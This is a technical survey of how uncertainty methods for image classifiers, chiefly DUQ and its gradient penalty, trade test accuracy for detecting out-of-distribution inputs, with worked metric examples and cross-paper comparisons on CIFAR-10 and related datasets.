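# What uncertainty methods cost in test accuracy, and what they return in detecting unfamiliar inputs

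## Accuracy, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and researchers usually judge it by its test accuracy, the share of new pictures that it puts in the right class. A hospital or a carmaker may also want a signal that a particular prediction is unreliable, or that the picture belongs to none of the classes. Many methods add such a signal, but some slightly reduce the classifier's accuracy.

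The best-known example of trading accuracy for better detection is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a network that classifies a picture by its distance from a central point for each class. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained DUQ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with and without a gradient penalty, a training term that keeps the output's sensitivity to changes in the picture near a chosen value. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% but made the network better at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which it had never trained on. Its AUROC, a detection measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.861 to 0.927. This result raises the questions of whether such a trade-off is real or partly measurement noise, whether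 it is necessary, and when it is worth making.

### What a classifier puts out

A neural classifier computes one number per class, the logits *z*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For instance, logits of 6, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot output "none of these".

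An in-distribution (ID) input, such as an image from the ordinary test set, comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source and usually belongs to none of the training classes. OOD inputs are called near if they closely resemble the training classes and far if they hardly resemble them.

There are two kinds of reasons to be unsure about an input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input or label. For example, if a network that reads handwritten digits is given a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8, human readers would disagree about the label, and a million more training digits would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks when such data is added. A clear photograph of a frog is an example for the same network, because its training data contained nothing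 like it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for in-distribution (ID) inputs; it makes no sense to ask whether the frog is a 3 or an 8.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are indistinguishable at 32 by 32 pixels. The uncertainty about their labels counts as aleatoric, though sharper photographs would presumably resolve many of these cases.

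To detect unfamiliar inputs, a system needs an uncertainty score, a single number per input that is higher when the model is less sure. The simplest is one minus the softmax confidence, but that confidence can be badly misleading. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Black-and-white photographs got 87%. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.95 for photographs against digits. A method that gives up test accuracy for better detection has to outperform this score, which requires no change to the classifier.

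### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature, and experimenters mostly use them in pairs, one to train on and the other to play the stranger.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 different classes, which makes it the usual near OOD set for CIFAR-10.
- SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs, with about 26,000 test images, and serves as a far OOD set for CIFAR-10.
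- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- FashionMNIST copies the format of MNIST with pictures of clothing in place of digits.

### How to score a detector

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. Suppose a model gives four ID inputs the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.15, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. There are sixteen ways to pair an OOD input with an ID one. The three highest OOD scores beat every ID score, which makes twelve wins, and the OOD input at 0.15 beats two more. The AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. (The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to a plot of OOD inputs caught against ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under that plot equals the pair count.)

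AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, therefore uses a single threshold. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of four OOD inputs means catching all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.15. The system then also flags the ID inputs with scores of 0.20 and 0.60, which gives a false-positive rate of 50%.

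Papers differ on which inputs they count as positives, and this changes the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) counts OOD inputs as positives, as the example just did. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ID inputs as positives, so its rate is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. On the same eight scores, that rate is 25%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

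AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the system flags, and AUPR is the average precision across all levels of recall. The toy detector's AUPR is 0.92. If ID inputs were ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, AUROC would stay at 0.875 but AUPR would fall to 0.79, because catching the last OOD input would bring twenty false alarms instead of two. A detector with no skill has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of inputs that are OOD, so an AUPR is almost impossible to interpret without knowing that share.

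These measures can give different impressions of the same detector. In the CIFAR-10 results of *Mining the Shadows* (2026), plain softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.880, which seems respectable, but its false-positive rate is 48%. This means that at the threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, nearly half of the other group is misclassified. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, has a very slightly higher AUROC and a somewhat worse false-positive rate of 51%. Both differences are within the run-to-run spread, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the two methods.

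### Unfamiliar, wrong and overconfident

OOD detection is one of three purposes people expect an uncertainty score to serve. Another is misclassification detection, which means using the score to tell wrong predictions from right ones on ID inputs. AUROC can also measure this, with errors in place of OOD inputs, and papers do not always make clear which AUROC they report.

A method can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still fail to separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared methods on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, using corrupted versions of the photographs as the OOD set. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, detected the corrupted photographs best but could not separate right from wrong predictions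 on the clean ones. Its lead in detection is also somewhat suspect, because it was the only method tuned on corruptions of that exact strength, and the lead vanished at the next severity level.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Paplhám's group derive the best possible score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the input's density in the outside source divided by its density in the training source, regardless of the labels. For misclassification detection, it is the expected error of the prediction, which depends on the labels.

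Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Of fourteen methods, a deep ensemble (separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged) was the best at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.902. It came only seventh at ordering inputs by their risk of error, partly because of the choice of score. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, the same ensemble got 0.616 when it ordered inputs by its estimate of epistemic uncertainty and 0.275 when it used its total uncertainty.

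The third job is calibration, which concerns the level of confidence rather than the order. About 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes it by sorting test predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Good calibration guarantees very little about detection. A classifier with 95% accuracy that gave every input a confidence of exactly 95% would have no calibration error on its test set, but an AUROC of 0.5 on any detection task. A method can also be better at detection but worse calibrated. In *VOLTA* (2026), MC Dropout, which averages several passes through a network with random units switched off, had a higher AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 than the paper's own method, but considerably worse calibration.

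"Better uncertainty" can mean an improvement in any of the three jobs, so anyone who claims that a method achieves it by giving up a percentage point of accuracy needs to specify which job improved.

### How to measure an accuracy cost

A method's accuracy drop is the ID test accuracy of a softmax baseline minus the method's own, in percentage points. The baseline is a single network of the same architecture, trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss (which penalises low probability on the correct class) and no uncertainty method.

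A fair comparison needs the same architecture and training recipe, because both can affect accuracy far more than the uncertainty method does. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, removed data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images) from a standard CIFAR-10 recipe, and average accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 87.5%. Comparisons across papers can mislead for the same reason. Mukhoti's group trained DUQ on a larger network and got 94.6%, which is higher than the 94.1% of the softmax baseline in the original DUQ paper. Comparing those two numbers would suggest that DUQ improves accuracy, but within either paper it lowers accuracy by around one point.

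Measured accuracy also varies with noise from two sources. The first is the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common. Jordan ran one recipe 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points, with a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Comparing single runs can therefore show a half-point loss in accuracy that the method didn't cause, especially if someone picked the best of several baselines.

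Jordan also showed that networks trained from lucky seeds are hardly better than the others. Jordan split the test set in two and found that the top quarter of runs on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half. The lucky runs scored higher because they happened to get more borderline test images right.

The second source is the test set, which is only a sample. For accuracy *p* on *n* images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 0.22 points at 95% on 10,000 images. If two classifiers with the DUQ accuracies, 94.2% and 93.2%, each had an independent test set of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.34 points. The one-point gap would then be roughly three standard errors, which is convincing enough, but a gap of 0.3 points would not be convincing.

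Testing both classifiers on the same images measures the difference between them much more precisely than using independent test sets. The classifiers tend to struggle with the same images, and an image that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. Suppose that, on a test set of 10,000 images, the baseline alone is right on 300 and the method alone on 200. The difference is 100 images, or one point, and its standard error is about √500, or 22 images, so the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. With 150 and 50 disagreements, the same gap would be about seven standard errors.

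By these standards, DUQ's drop in accuracy looks real. The original paper reports spreads of 0.2 and 0.4 points around its two accuracies. If those are standard deviations over five runs, as in its FashionMNIST experiment, the one-point drop is about five times the standard error from seed noise. Mukhoti's group averaged 25 runs and found a larger gap, and the spread was much smaller relative to that gap.

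How large the cost is still depends on the comparator.

| Source | DUQ compared with | Comparator's accuracy | DUQ's accuracy | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | Single softmax network | 94.1% | 93.2% | 0.9 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | Ensemble of softmax networks | 95.2% | 93.2% | 2.0 |
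| Mukhoti and colleagues | Single softmax network | 95.98% | 94.6% | 1.4 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Ensemble of five softmax networks | 96.59% | 94.6% | 2.0 |

The gain also depends on the baseline, which makes the opening result less impressive. The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC by 0.066, but DUQ without the penalty was a worse detector than an ordinary softmax network. That network had an AUROC of 0.906 against SVHN, so DUQ with the penalty improved on it by 0.021. It did not improve on an ensemble of five, which had an AUROC of 0.933.

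The fair comparison depends on whether the user is short of compute for training or at test time. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute where possible. In the original DUQ experiments, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 103 for DUQ with the penalty and 105 for five softmax networks. DUQ should therefore be compared with the ensemble if training time is the limit, and it is two points less accurate. At test time DUQ ran about four times faster than the ensemble and only 25% slower than the single network. Someone who has to classify pictures on a phone could reasonably compare DUQ with the single network instead, which is one point more accurate than DUQ.

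## DUQ: how a distance-based classifier loses accuracy

DUQ's output layer measures distances instead of computing softmax probabilities, and its training adds a gradient penalty. Either difference from an ordinary classifier could reduce accuracy. In the original experiments, only the gradient penalty did, but later experiments by other groups fit that explanation less well.

### How DUQ classifies a picture

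DUQ is a modern version of the radial basis function (RBF) network, a 1990s design that classifies inputs by how close they are to stored points. Researchers soon stopped using RBF networks for images because the stored points were unstable during training and the learning signal weakened. DUQ keeps the basic design but uses a new loss and a new way of moving the points.

The network begins with a feature extractor *f*. For CIFAR-10 this is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, without its softmax layer. It turns a picture *x* into 512 numbers, the picture's features. Every class *c* then has a matrix W_c, which maps the features to a new list of *n* numbers, and a centroid e_c, which is a point in the same *n*-dimensional space. A function called the kernel measures how close the picture comes to the centroid:

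K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The kernel is 1 if the picture is exactly at the centroid and approaches 0 as the picture moves away. The length scale σ sets how fast the kernel falls. At σ = 0.1, which worked best on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the kernel is 0.90 when the mean squared difference between the picture's coordinates and the centroid's is 0.002. It drops to 0.37 when the difference is 0.02, and below 0.01 when the difference is 0.1.

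DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and its uncertainty score is the distance to that class's centroid. The kernel values do not have to sum to one, so all ten can be close to zero, which in effect marks the input as belonging to none of the classes.

The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, an approach known as one-versus-rest:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

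Here y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the true class, −log K_c is the squared distance to the centroid divided by 2nσ², so the loss pulls a picture strongly towards the right centroid even when the picture starts far away. This solves the old problem of the fading signal. The loss also pushes the picture away from the other classes' centroids, but this push becomes negligible once the kernel is close to zero.

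Gradient descent adjusts the extractor and the class matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a running average of where the training pictures of its class have landed. After every minibatch (a small group of training pictures that the network processes together), DUQ updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) × (number of pictures of class c in the minibatch)

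m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of W_c f(x) over those pictures)

The new centroid is m_c / N_c. With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, a single minibatch barely moves it. Each minibatch still pushes the centroids away from one another, so training also includes a standard penalty on large weights to keep them from drifting further and further apart.

With this setup and no gradient penalty, DUQ was as accurate as a softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained each model five times on FashionMNIST, and both averaged 92.4%. The two were also nearly equal on CIFAR-10. Classifying by distance therefore did not noticeably reduce accuracy in these experiments, which suggests that the loss comes from the penalty.

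### Feature collapse

The loss is lowest when every training picture of a class lands on the same point. A red lorry and a white lorry should both land on the lorry centroid, so the extractor learns to discard colour. This doesn't harm classification and may well help it. But the loss doesn't determine where other inputs should land. An extractor that discards most of the differences between lorries may also discard the differences between a lorry and a house number, so the house number can land on the lorry centroid too.

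This is feature collapse, in which the network maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs, so no score computed from those features can separate the two. The class matrices reduce the risk somewhat because they let DUQ ignore a feature for one class and use it for another. But they were clearly not enough on CIFAR-10, given how poorly DUQ detected house numbers without the penalty.

### The gradient penalty

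To counter feature collapse, DUQ adds a term to the loss:

λ × (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ describes how the sum of the kernel values changes when the pixels change slightly. The penalty is zero if the gradient has length one and grows if the network is more or less sensitive than that. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss.

The penalty has to be two-sided. A one-sided version, which only penalises gradients longer than one, makes the network smooth but does not prevent collapse, because a network that mapped every picture to the same point would have a gradient of zero and incur no penalty. Earlier researchers had mostly used gradient penalties to reduce sensitivity, for better generalisation or robustness to small malicious changes in the input. DUQ's penalty also pushes sensitivity up, which one would expect to hurt classification.

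On two moons, a toy dataset of 1,000 points on two interlocking crescents, DUQ with the two-sided penalty had high confidence on the crescents and low confidence everywhere else. With the one-sided penalty or none, it also had high confidence in patches far from any data.

It is unclear why the penalty works as well as it does. A gradient points in one direction, and the penalty does not limit sensitivity in directions at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation speculative and concede that collapse still seems mathematically possible. They also tried applying the penalty to the features themselves, which makes more sense in theory. Computing that gradient exactly takes a lot of computation, so they estimated it from random projections, but the results were poor on larger datasets. They also tried reversible networks, whose features preserve all the information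 in the input. These did well on the two moons dataset, but on high-dimensional data they did not give both good accuracy and good uncertainty. This suggests that a good image classifier has to discard some information.

The shape of the kernel creates a more direct conflict between the penalty and the classification loss. The kernel peaks at the centroid, so its slope there is zero. A training picture that lies exactly on its own centroid and far from the others therefore has no classification loss but gets the full penalty, λ × (0 − 1)² = λ, which DUQ set to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If the picture moves off the peak until its kernel value drops to 0.90, its classification loss rises to only 0.1, so the move lowers the total loss as long as the slope there is close to one. The penalty thus pushes training pictures slightly off centre. This need not reduce accuracy, since a picture slightly off its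 centroid still gets the right label, but it could matter for borderline pictures. The shift cannot be very large, because most CIFAR-10 test pictures still had kernel values very close to 1.

The penalty also makes training much slower, because the computer has to differentiate a gradient. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it.

### An example with two features

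van Amersfoort and colleagues use a small example to argue that sensitivity can be at odds with accuracy. An input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The most accurate classifier possible is then sign(x₁), and it ignores x₂ completely.

Suppose this classifier receives the input (1, 1000). Its x₁ is ordinary, so the classifier outputs "positive", as it would for any other input with x₁ = 1. But x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from the average. A network can detect that the input is abnormal only if it keeps x₂, and training for accuracy does not reward it for doing so.

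Whether the system should flag this input depends on what x₂ is. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the system should ignore it. We can't tell these cases apart from the training data, because x₂ has no bearing on the labels in either.

The group concludes that forcing a network to represent changes in its input can make accurate classification harder, because some of the changes are irrelevant. That "can" is justified, but the example does not show that a network *must* give up accuracy in order to notice x₂. A distance-based classifier can do both. Let the features be x₁ and x₂ themselves, and put the two centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The squared distances from an input to the centroids are

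(x₁ − 1)² + x₂² and (x₁ + 1)² + x₂²

The x₂² term appears in both squared distances, so it cancels when DUQ compares them. The nearer centroid is always the one on the same side as x₁, and no classifier can be more accurate. For the input (1, 1000), the squared distances are 1,000,000 and 1,000,004, so both kernel values are practically zero and DUQ flags the input.

However, DUQ's loss penalizes this solution. With two coordinates and σ = 0.1, an extractor that keeps x₂ but multiplies it by a factor *s* adds 25s²x₂² to the loss for the true class, or 25s² on average. Ignoring the label noise, the loss is lowest at s = 0, where the extractor discards x₂. Accuracy is the same for every value of *s*, so feature collapse in this example comes from the loss and not from any need for accuracy.

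The gradient penalty would not necessarily fix the problem either. It requires the gradient to have length one, and a network could meet that requirement through x₁ alone while ignoring x₂.

Preserving irrelevant variation lowers accuracy only when capacity and data are limited, which they are not in the example. Photographs vary in thousands of irrelevant ways, such as lighting, background and camera angle. A network that has to preserve this variation has less capacity left for distinguishing the classes, and more accidental patterns to fit in 50,000 training pictures. When engineers know that some variation is irrelevant, they can build that knowledge into the network. Convolutional layers, for instance, treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. For other variation, only experiments can show how much the extra sensitivity reduces accuracy.

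### What the penalty did in the original experiments

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST five times at each of seven values of λ. They measured how well it separated FashionMNIST's clothing images from two OOD sets, MNIST (digits) and NotMNIST (letters).

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC against MNIST | AUROC against NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.948 | 0.933 |
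| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.948 | 0.938 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.932 | 0.946 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.934 | 0.945 |

A weak penalty (λ = 0.05) did not reduce accuracy and gave the best detection of MNIST digits, raising the AUROC from 0.948 without the penalty to 0.955. That gain is only about two standard errors, so it is somewhat doubtful. Stronger penalties worsened both accuracy and detection. At λ = 1.0, accuracy was half a percentage point lower than without the penalty, and the AUROC was 0.934, down from 0.948. Both drops are several times larger than the noise between runs.

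Nearly all of DUQ's advantage on FashionMNIST came from the distance-based output layer. DUQ without any penalty detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network with the same architecture and accuracy. On this dataset, DUQ improved detection with almost no loss of accuracy. An ensemble of five softmax networks was more accurate, at 93.6%, but much worse at detecting digits, with an AUROC of 0.861.

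On CIFAR-10 the two parts of DUQ switched roles: the output layer made detection worse, and the penalty more than made up for it.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 94.1% ± 0.2 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 94.2% ± 0.2 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 93.2% ± 0.4 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| Softmax ensemble | 95.2% | 0.933 ± 0.008 |

(The AUROC in the last row is for five networks. The accuracy is for an ensemble of "several".)

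The penalty also made detection more consistent from run to run. The group suspects that pictures within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that the loss pushes the network harder to collapse them. That would explain why the penalty matters more here than on FashionMNIST, where pictures of the same class look more alike.

Even with the penalty, many house numbers landed near a centroid. Their kernel values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, while those of most CIFAR-10 pictures were close to 1. An ensemble of only three softmax networks had an AUROC of 0.926, practically the same as DUQ's, and ten networks reached 0.941.

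### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Engineers usually choose training settings by accuracy on validation data, which they hold back from training. The DUQ group chose the length scale σ this way, with the penalty switched off. This does not work for λ because the penalty tends to lower accuracy, so the procedure would favour a value at or near zero and defeat the penalty's purpose. Choosing λ by AUROC on the OOD test set would be unfair, because the builders of a real system do not know in advance which unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

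For FashionMNIST, the group chose λ using NotMNIST and then tested on MNIST, which they considered reasonable because the best value was the same for both sets. But the AUROC against NotMNIST was 0.946 at both λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, with a spread between runs of more than 0.01. Using NotMNIST, the group could just as easily have chosen λ = 0.5, which was the worst setting for detecting MNIST.

The DUQ paper chose λ for CIFAR-10 without any OOD data. It used misclassification detection instead, picking the λ whose uncertainty score best separated right from wrong predictions on 10,000 validation images. The paper reasonably argues that nobody has a representative set of unprecedented traffic situations, or of MRI scans showing a disease that doctors have never seen. The procedure led to λ = 0.5 and good detection of house numbers, but it isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere, because the best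 score for misclassification detection is not the best score for OOD detection.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) later trained DUQ on MNIST with a range of penalty weights and tested it on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The stronger the penalty, the worse its uncertainty score separated right from wrong predictions, with a correlation of −0.83. The network was small and had no convolutions, and rotated digits are not validation data. Still, choosing the penalty weight that best detects misclassification might well mean using no penalty at all on such a task.

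The same group chose its settings by validation loss, and its appendix lists the selected penalty weight, λ, as zero for the digit and clothing datasets and for CIFAR-10. This is what one would expect from the argument against choosing λ by accuracy. It also means the group probably tested DUQ without its main protection against feature collapse.

### Later comparisons

Three other groups trained DUQ on CIFAR-10, and all three found a larger drop in accuracy than the original 0.9 points. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) reported one of these results in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, which introduced SNGP, a competing method that combines spectral normalisation with a different distance-aware output layer.

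| Source | Network | Softmax accuracy | DUQ accuracy | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 93.2% | 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.3 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.98% | 94.6% | 1.4 |
| Postels and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 86.0% | 2.2 |

The two middle rows agree closely. They come from different groups that used the same large architecture and averaged over 10 and 25 runs, so the estimate of a 1.3 or 1.4 point loss in accuracy on that network seems reliable.

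The last row is weaker evidence. Both of its accuracies are far below the others, possibly because the group flipped the training pictures and varied their brightness and contrast but did not crop them at random. The group also trained the softmax network and DUQ with different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), so the 2.2 points may partly come from that difference. The model is a ResNet-50 in the main text but a ResNet-18 in the appendix that gives the penalty weight as zero, so there is some doubt about which settings belong to which result.

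In the most careful of these comparisons, DUQ did not keep its advantage in detection, which makes its larger loss of accuracy harder to accept. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it on three OOD sets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small versions of ImageNet photographs.

| OOD set | Softmax AUROC | DUQ AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.859 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.868 |

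The difference on SVHN is within the noise, but the other two differences are many times larger than the reported spread. DUQ's calibration error was also nearly twice the softmax network's. On this architecture, choosing DUQ would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and made the uncertainty estimates worse.

DUQ's AUROC against house numbers was slightly higher than in the original paper, but the softmax network's had risen much more, so DUQ no longer had a lead.

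The SNGP paper appears to contradict this. It reports AUPR instead of AUROC, and with SVHN as the OOD set, DUQ scored 0.973 and the softmax network 0.781. However, the softmax figure looks wrong. MC Dropout on the same architecture scored 0.971, and a softmax network with spectral normalisation as the only change scored 0.974. Even a softmax network trained on CIFAR-100, a much harder task, scored 0.882 against SVHN. The comparison with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set is more believable, and there DUQ's lead was small, 0.854 to 0.835.

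Postels and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.843 for DUQ against SVHN, well below the 0.937 of an ensemble. Their DUQ score is close to the 0.861 reported in the original DUQ paper without the penalty, which fits the statement in their appendix that the penalty weight was zero.

Measurements of DUQ's speed at test time differ widely. The original paper found it 25% slower than a softmax network. Later, the SNGP paper found it more than twice as slow (8.7 milliseconds per picture against 3.9), while Postels and colleagues found no difference. Speed was the main argument for preferring DUQ to an ensemble, so anyone considering it would benefit from timing it on their own hardware.

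### Failures with more classes

Two groups could not train DUQ on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues report that the one-versus-rest objective did not converge, and they left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 results. Postels and colleagues attribute their failure to the centroids, which became very noisy with so many classes and so few pictures of each. DUQ also failed to converge for them on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a picture.

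Simple arithmetic makes the explanation about centroids plausible. With minibatches of 128 pictures, the size that group used for CIFAR-10, each CIFAR-10 class contributes about 13 pictures to a minibatch. Each CIFAR-100 class contributes 1.3 on average, and about 28% of minibatches contain no picture of a given class. A CIFAR-100 centroid averaged over the same number of minibatches therefore uses a tenth as many pictures and is roughly three times as noisy. Averaging over more minibatches would reduce the noise, but the extractor changes throughout training, so the centroid would increasingly reflect where the extractor used to place pictures. At γ = 0.999, the average already reaches back about a thousand minibatches, or two and a half passes through the training data.

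The SNGP paper reports that DUQ reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.8% for the softmax network, and was slightly worse at detecting both SVHN and CIFAR-10 pictures. However, it is not entirely clear which model was trained, because a table lists DUQ with its usual RBF output layer but the text describes it as based on a Gaussian process layer. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and SNGP uses an approximate one as its output layer. If the text is right, this was not the original DUQ, and the result does not show that DUQ's own output layer can handle 100 classes.

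In the longer journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) explicitly state that they replaced DUQ's RBF layer with their Gaussian process layer because RBF networks are hard to optimise and to scale to many classes. They kept the gradient penalty and call the result DUQ-GP. They left DUQ out of their ImageNet experiments, which involve 1,000 classes, because they found it difficult to scale and likely to be less accurate than an ordinary network.

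### Where the accuracy goes

Three explanations for DUQ's accuracy cost are in circulation: the penalty itself, a conflict between the penalty and the architecture, and unstable centroids.

The original CIFAR-10 experiment is still the best evidence that the penalty lowers accuracy, because only λ changed. Accuracy also fell steadily on FashionMNIST, but by less.

The conflict with the architecture concerns residual connections, which nearly all deep image networks use. A residual block does not compute its output from scratch. It adds a correction *g* to its input:

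h(x) = x + g(x)

When the input is a single number, a residual block x + g(x) has slope 1 + g′(x). For the slope to have size one, g′(x) must be 0 or −2. The correction g(x) is usually small, so 0 is the easier solution, but the block then only adds a constant to its input and contributes nothing to the classification. Liu and colleagues warned in a 2020 paper that a two-sided penalty can push residual blocks towards this state. In a 2022 paper, they added that the penalty can destabilise the training of deep residual networks.

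This argument applies most directly to a penalty on each block. DUQ's penalty covers the whole network, from the pixels to the summed kernel values, and a network can satisfy it even if individual blocks stretch or shrink distances. The original results are consistent with a conflict between the penalty and residual connections. At λ = 0.5, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for the FashionMNIST network, which had no residual connections, and by 1.0 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 is also the harder dataset, which alone could explain the difference. A fair test would train networks with and without residual connections on the same data.

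The 2022 experiments with DUQ-GP are more informative because they include a network with the same Gaussian process layer but no penalty. Each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC against SVHN | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.8% | 0.946 | 80.4% | 0.799 |
| Gaussian process layer, no penalty | 95.8% | 0.964 | 80.3% | 0.835 |
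| DUQ-GP (same layer with penalty) | 95.8% | 0.939 | 79.7% | 0.777 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it over-constrains the network on harder tasks. It worsened the detection of house numbers on both datasets. But DUQ-GP has no kernel values to sum, so its penalty must apply to a different output than DUQ's does.

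These results also suggest that the RBF layer and its centroids reduce accuracy. In 2020, DUQ was 1.3 points less accurate than softmax on CIFAR-10. In 2022, DUQ-GP, which used the same architecture and still had a gradient penalty, was no less accurate than softmax. If the RBF layer is what changed between the two papers, it accounts for most of the loss. The 2.2-point loss in the comparison by Postels and colleagues would fit this explanation, since the penalty there was apparently switched off, but the mismatch in optimisers could also explain it.

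It is puzzling that the RBF layer did not lower accuracy in the original paper, where the penalty caused the entire loss. The findings may be consistent if the layer and the penalty are harmful mainly in combination. The kernel is flat at its centroid, so an RBF layer with a gradient penalty has to hold its training pictures slightly away from the point where the classification loss is lowest. A Gaussian process layer has no such peak at the centre of each class, and without the penalty, nothing keeps the pictures away from an RBF layer's peak. This is a conjecture, but testing it would take only four sets of runs on one architecture, with each output layer trained with and without the penalty.

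## SNGP, DUE and DDU: keeping accuracy while detecting unfamiliar inputs

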